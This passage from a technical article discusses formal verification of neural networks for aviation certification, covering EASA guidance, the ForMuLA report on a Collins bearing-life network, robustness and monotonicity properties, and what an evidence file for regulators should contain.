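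EASA has also managed a research project on those methods, funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* presents the findings of the project, which aimed to recommend methods and tools for the learning-assurance objectives and included collision avoidance for drones among its test cases. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

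Industry is writing a separate process standard through a joint committee of SAE, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards. Cofer's slides call it AS6983, and later documents use ARP6983 or ED-324. The 2023 outline had four stages:

1. Define the operating conditions, collect data that represents them and train the model.
2. Verify the trained model for unintended behaviour.
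3. Implement the model in conventional software or hardware.
4. Show that the implementation preserves the verified properties on the target hardware.

The second stage uses "stability" and "robustness" in unusual senses. Stability is how the network responds to small changes around training points, and robustness is how it responds near the edge of its permitted operating conditions. A certificate for a small ball around an input is therefore evidence of stability. A developer who files it under robustness would leave the robustness objective without evidence.

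Cofer expects the first approvals to go to two groups of networks. The first is networks whose failure would have only minor effects, for which ordinary testing may be nearly enough. The second is networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, such as speeds and distances, which could in principle be approved even for the most critical functions. Developers of the second group would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour, but they could use conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing instead of formal methods such as a proof from a verifier. Approval of networks that process images would come later.

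The table compares the texts on the points that matter most to someone with a certificate.

| Text | Latest status | Requires a certificate? | Who chooses the radius or threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Standard since August 2023 | Describes how to seek a proof; use is voluntary | Developer |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft, voting closed by June 2026 | No | Developer, before the assessment |
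| AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted in 2024, obligations delayed in 2026 | No | Provider |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | No, formal methods are an option | Applicant |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Outlined as a draft in 2023 | Not in the outline | Applicant |

### ForMuLA and the Collins network

In April 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a report on how formal methods could help applicants meet the learning-assurance objectives. According to EASA's summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several key objectives, but the tools need further development before they can handle large models. EASA does not recommend any particular tool. Collins had a commercial interest in the outcome, since one of its stated goals was to become a technology leader in the area.

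The report's test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment from sensor readings over a window of time. The estimate helps maintenance crews decide when to replace a bearing. Ladner and colleagues describe three versions that Collins contributed to the verification competition. All are convolutional ReLU networks trained on the same data, but they differ in number of filters and input size. Kirov and Rollini (2024) made the networks, example properties and test data public in *Benchmark*, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

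Collins defined three kinds of property for these networks.

**Robustness.** Between two and 16 of the input values can change, by 5% to 40%, and the estimate has to stay close to its original value. (In the terms of the aviation process, this is stability.) Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives a formula for this kind of property. For a network f with a single output, and an allowed range for that output from l to u, the violation at a changed input z is:

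violation = max( f(z) − u, l − f(z) )

The property holds if the violation is never above zero. Suppose the original estimate is 200 hours and the allowed range is 180 to 220. If a verifier proves that the estimate stays between 188 and 214 hours, the violation is at most max(214 − 220, 180 − 188) = −6, so the property holds. If the verifier's upper limit were 223, the result would be inconclusive, because the true maximum might still be below 220.

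A monotonicity property requires that the estimated life not increase when the readings shift in a direction that indicates more wear. The competition properties use shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point. A check that compares each shifted input only with the original can miss violations. Suppose the estimate is 200 hours at the original readings, 185 after a 5% shift and 195 after a 10% shift. The check would pass, even though the estimate rises by ten hours between the two shifts. To catch this, the verifier has to compare every pair of shifted inputs.

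An **if-then** property requires the estimate to lie within an expected range whenever the inputs lie within given ranges. In an invented example, the estimate must be below 50 hours if every vibration reading in the window is above a certain level. Unlike the other two kinds, this property isn't tied to a particular test point, so it is the closest to an ordinary engineering requirement. However, the ranges may include combinations of readings that no real bearing would produce, and a counterexample might be one of these.

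### What the Collins proofs establish

Collins wanted to know whether the network was stable and monotonic on all inputs, but proving that directly was impractical. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023), Kirov, Rollini and colleagues therefore replaced each global property with many local ones, defined at the points of the test dataset. They used abstract interpretation to try to prove the local properties and simulations to search for counterexamples.

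The paper concludes that its numerical results confirm the approach is applicable, but it leaves to future work whether the local properties are an adequate substitute for the global one and how large the error could be. Each proof is local, so even with a proof at every test point, the network might behave differently at an input that none of them covers.

| Property | Claim that a proof supports | What remains to be shown |
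|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Limited errors in the chosen readings do not move the estimate out of its allowed range, at the tested points | That other readings are reliable, and that the test points represent real use |
| Monotonicity | Signs of more wear do not raise the estimate, at the tested points and for the tested shifts | That the same holds elsewhere and for other shifts |
| If-then | The estimate is in the expected range for every input within the stated ranges | That engineers chose the right ranges, and that these cover enough of the operating conditions |

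In the robustness row, the number of changed inputs matters as much as the percentage. A fault in a sensor's power supply might shift every reading in the window at once, and a proof for 16 changed values would not cover that fault. The safety analysis of the sensors should therefore determine which inputs the property allows to vary.

The consequences of an error are also limited in this test case, because the estimate supports maintenance on the ground. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) explains that an operator can get credit for health monitoring under MSG-3, the industry's method for planning scheduled maintenance. The operator's aviation authority validates the algorithm, and the credit covers only tasks that do not affect safety. The paper also notes that assurance rules for this kind of analysis were still being written in November 2026. ForMuLA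 is therefore a useful demonstration of method, but not a precedent for approving a network that helps fly an aircraft.

The paper also proposes a simpler kind of model, a fuzzy tree, whose properties a solver could check. It states that no solver has been run, so the properties are provable in principle but not yet proved. Developers should make the same distinction in what they submit to a regulator.

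### Verification in commercial software

Formal verification is now available in mainstream engineering software. In release R2026a, MathWorks added an interface between MATLAB, its technical computing program, and the verifier α,β-CROWN. MathWorks' worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, checks that a collision-avoidance network advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

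The example shows how much preparation even a standard benchmark needs. MATLAB's version of the networks reverses the sign of the scores and normalises the data differently from the competition version. The user has to rescale the input limits and the weights of the first and last layers, then export the result to ONNX before starting the verifier. A mistake in any of these steps could produce a valid proof about the wrong network or the wrong range of inputs.

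MathWorks also helped pay for computing in the 2026 verification competition. The company's involvement is good evidence that engineers want these tools, but it doesn't establish that a regulator will accept the results. In aviation, a tool whose output replaces a required check usually has to be qualified for that purpose, and a verifier isn't qualified just because engineers can run it from MATLAB.

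### Should standards require formal verification?

The best argument for requiring certificates is that a verifier can reveal unintended behaviour in a network that structural coverage testing doesn't. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction. It also found a case in which the aircraft doesn't turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

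Formal results are also easier for a regulator to check than accuracy under attack, which depends on the attacker's skill. Two laboratories can test the same network and get very different accuracy figures, but a regulator can confirm a counterexample by running the network once and can repeat a proof with a second verifier. Aviation already has a process for accepting such evidence about conventional software in DO-333, a 2011 supplement on formal methods.

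Critics reply that the methods do not scale. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that formal verification is intractable beyond a few thousand neurons and requires full access to the model's weights, and it proposes statistical certification instead. That size limit is out of date, since four verifiers proved properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, in the 2026 competition. But most of those proofs allowed only some of the input values to change, and verifiers are still far from handling large language models.

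The need for access to the weights is a more lasting problem. A company that uses a model through a supplier's interface cannot run a verifier on it. The supplier could, but the company and its regulator would then have to trust the result. Randomized smoothing partly avoids this problem because it only requires running the model many times.

Another objection is that proofs cover only the properties someone has specified. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* points out that researchers have proved ten selected properties of ACAS Xu networks but have not formally proved that a network matches the intended policy across its whole input space. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them describes.

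A fixed numerical requirement could make systems worse. In De Palma's CIFAR-10 comparison at a radius of 8/255, a rule requiring 30% certified accuracy would select the network with certified training because its robustness is easier to prove, even though the adversarially trained network was much more accurate on unaltered pictures and also did better under attack.

For these reasons, a general standard is probably right to let the developer choose the radius and the method, as long as a competent person reviews the justification. This review is needed because the ISO texts do not prevent a developer from choosing a radius so small that nearly any network would pass. Mandatory proofs are much easier to justify for small networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as controllers and collision-avoidance systems. For these networks, verifiers can often settle every case, and engineers can state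 requirements that cover whole operating ranges.

### What an evidence file should contain

An evidence file has to connect a claim about the system to the output of a verifier, so that a reviewer can check every step in between. NASA (2024) has compiled the kinds of evidence needed to assure machine-learned components in aircraft, of which certificates are only a part. For the certificates themselves, the following items are a reasonable minimum:

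1. **The claim.** State it in plain language and name the legal requirement or certification objective it supports. Define words such as "robustness" and "stability", since their meaning differs between standards.
2. **The domain.** List the conditions under which the system will operate, with a range for each attribute and the reason for it.
3. **The properties.** Include the property files and a plain description of each. Explain the choice of norm, radius and permitted output by reference to real disturbances or attackers.
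4. **The threshold.** Record the pass mark, how it treats unsettled cases, and the date on which it was fixed.
5. **The network.** Identify the exact file with a cryptographic hash, describe every conversion from the trained model, and compare its outputs with those of the deployed system.
6. **The inputs.** Explain how the test points were chosen and confirm that nobody used them for training or tuning.
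7. **The results.** Report proofs, counterexamples and unsettled cases separately, with the time limit and hardware.
8. **The kind of guarantee.** State whether each result is deterministic or statistical, and whether it holds for each input or on average. Give the permitted error rate for statistical results.
9. **The counterexamples.** Explain the cause and consequence of each one, and what the developer did about it.
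10. **The verifier.** Give its version and settings, along with the results of an audit of the tool.
11. **The remaining risk.** List the changes that the certificates do not cover, and the tests, monitoring or backup systems that address them.
12. **The expiry conditions.** Specify which changes to the weights, the hardware or the operating conditions require a new analysis.

An invented entry for the bearing network shows why the fourth item matters. The claim is that measurement errors change the estimate by at most 20 hours. The property lets each of eight vibration readings vary by up to 10%, and the developer sets a 95% threshold for a random sample of 1,000 windows of sensor data.

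| Result | Windows |
|---|---|
| Proved | 941 |
| Counterexample found | 22 |
| Unsettled at the time limit | 37 |

The network falls nine proofs short if the threshold counts proven windows, but passes with 97.8% if it counts windows without a known counterexample. The developer could legitimately run the verifier for longer to settle some of the 37 remaining windows, but should not switch to the easier definition after seeing the results. The sample has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so even 950 proofs would not establish that 95% of all windows are provable.

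The 22 counterexamples need individual attention because the direction of the error matters. An estimate that is too low wastes money on an early replacement, while one that is too high could leave a worn bearing in service. The file should list underestimates and overestimates separately, and the developer might reasonably set a stricter limit for overestimates.

Under the AI Act, providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Verifiers change every year, so the documentation should include an archived copy of the verifier used and its dependencies. Otherwise a future reviewer may not be able to repeat the proofs.
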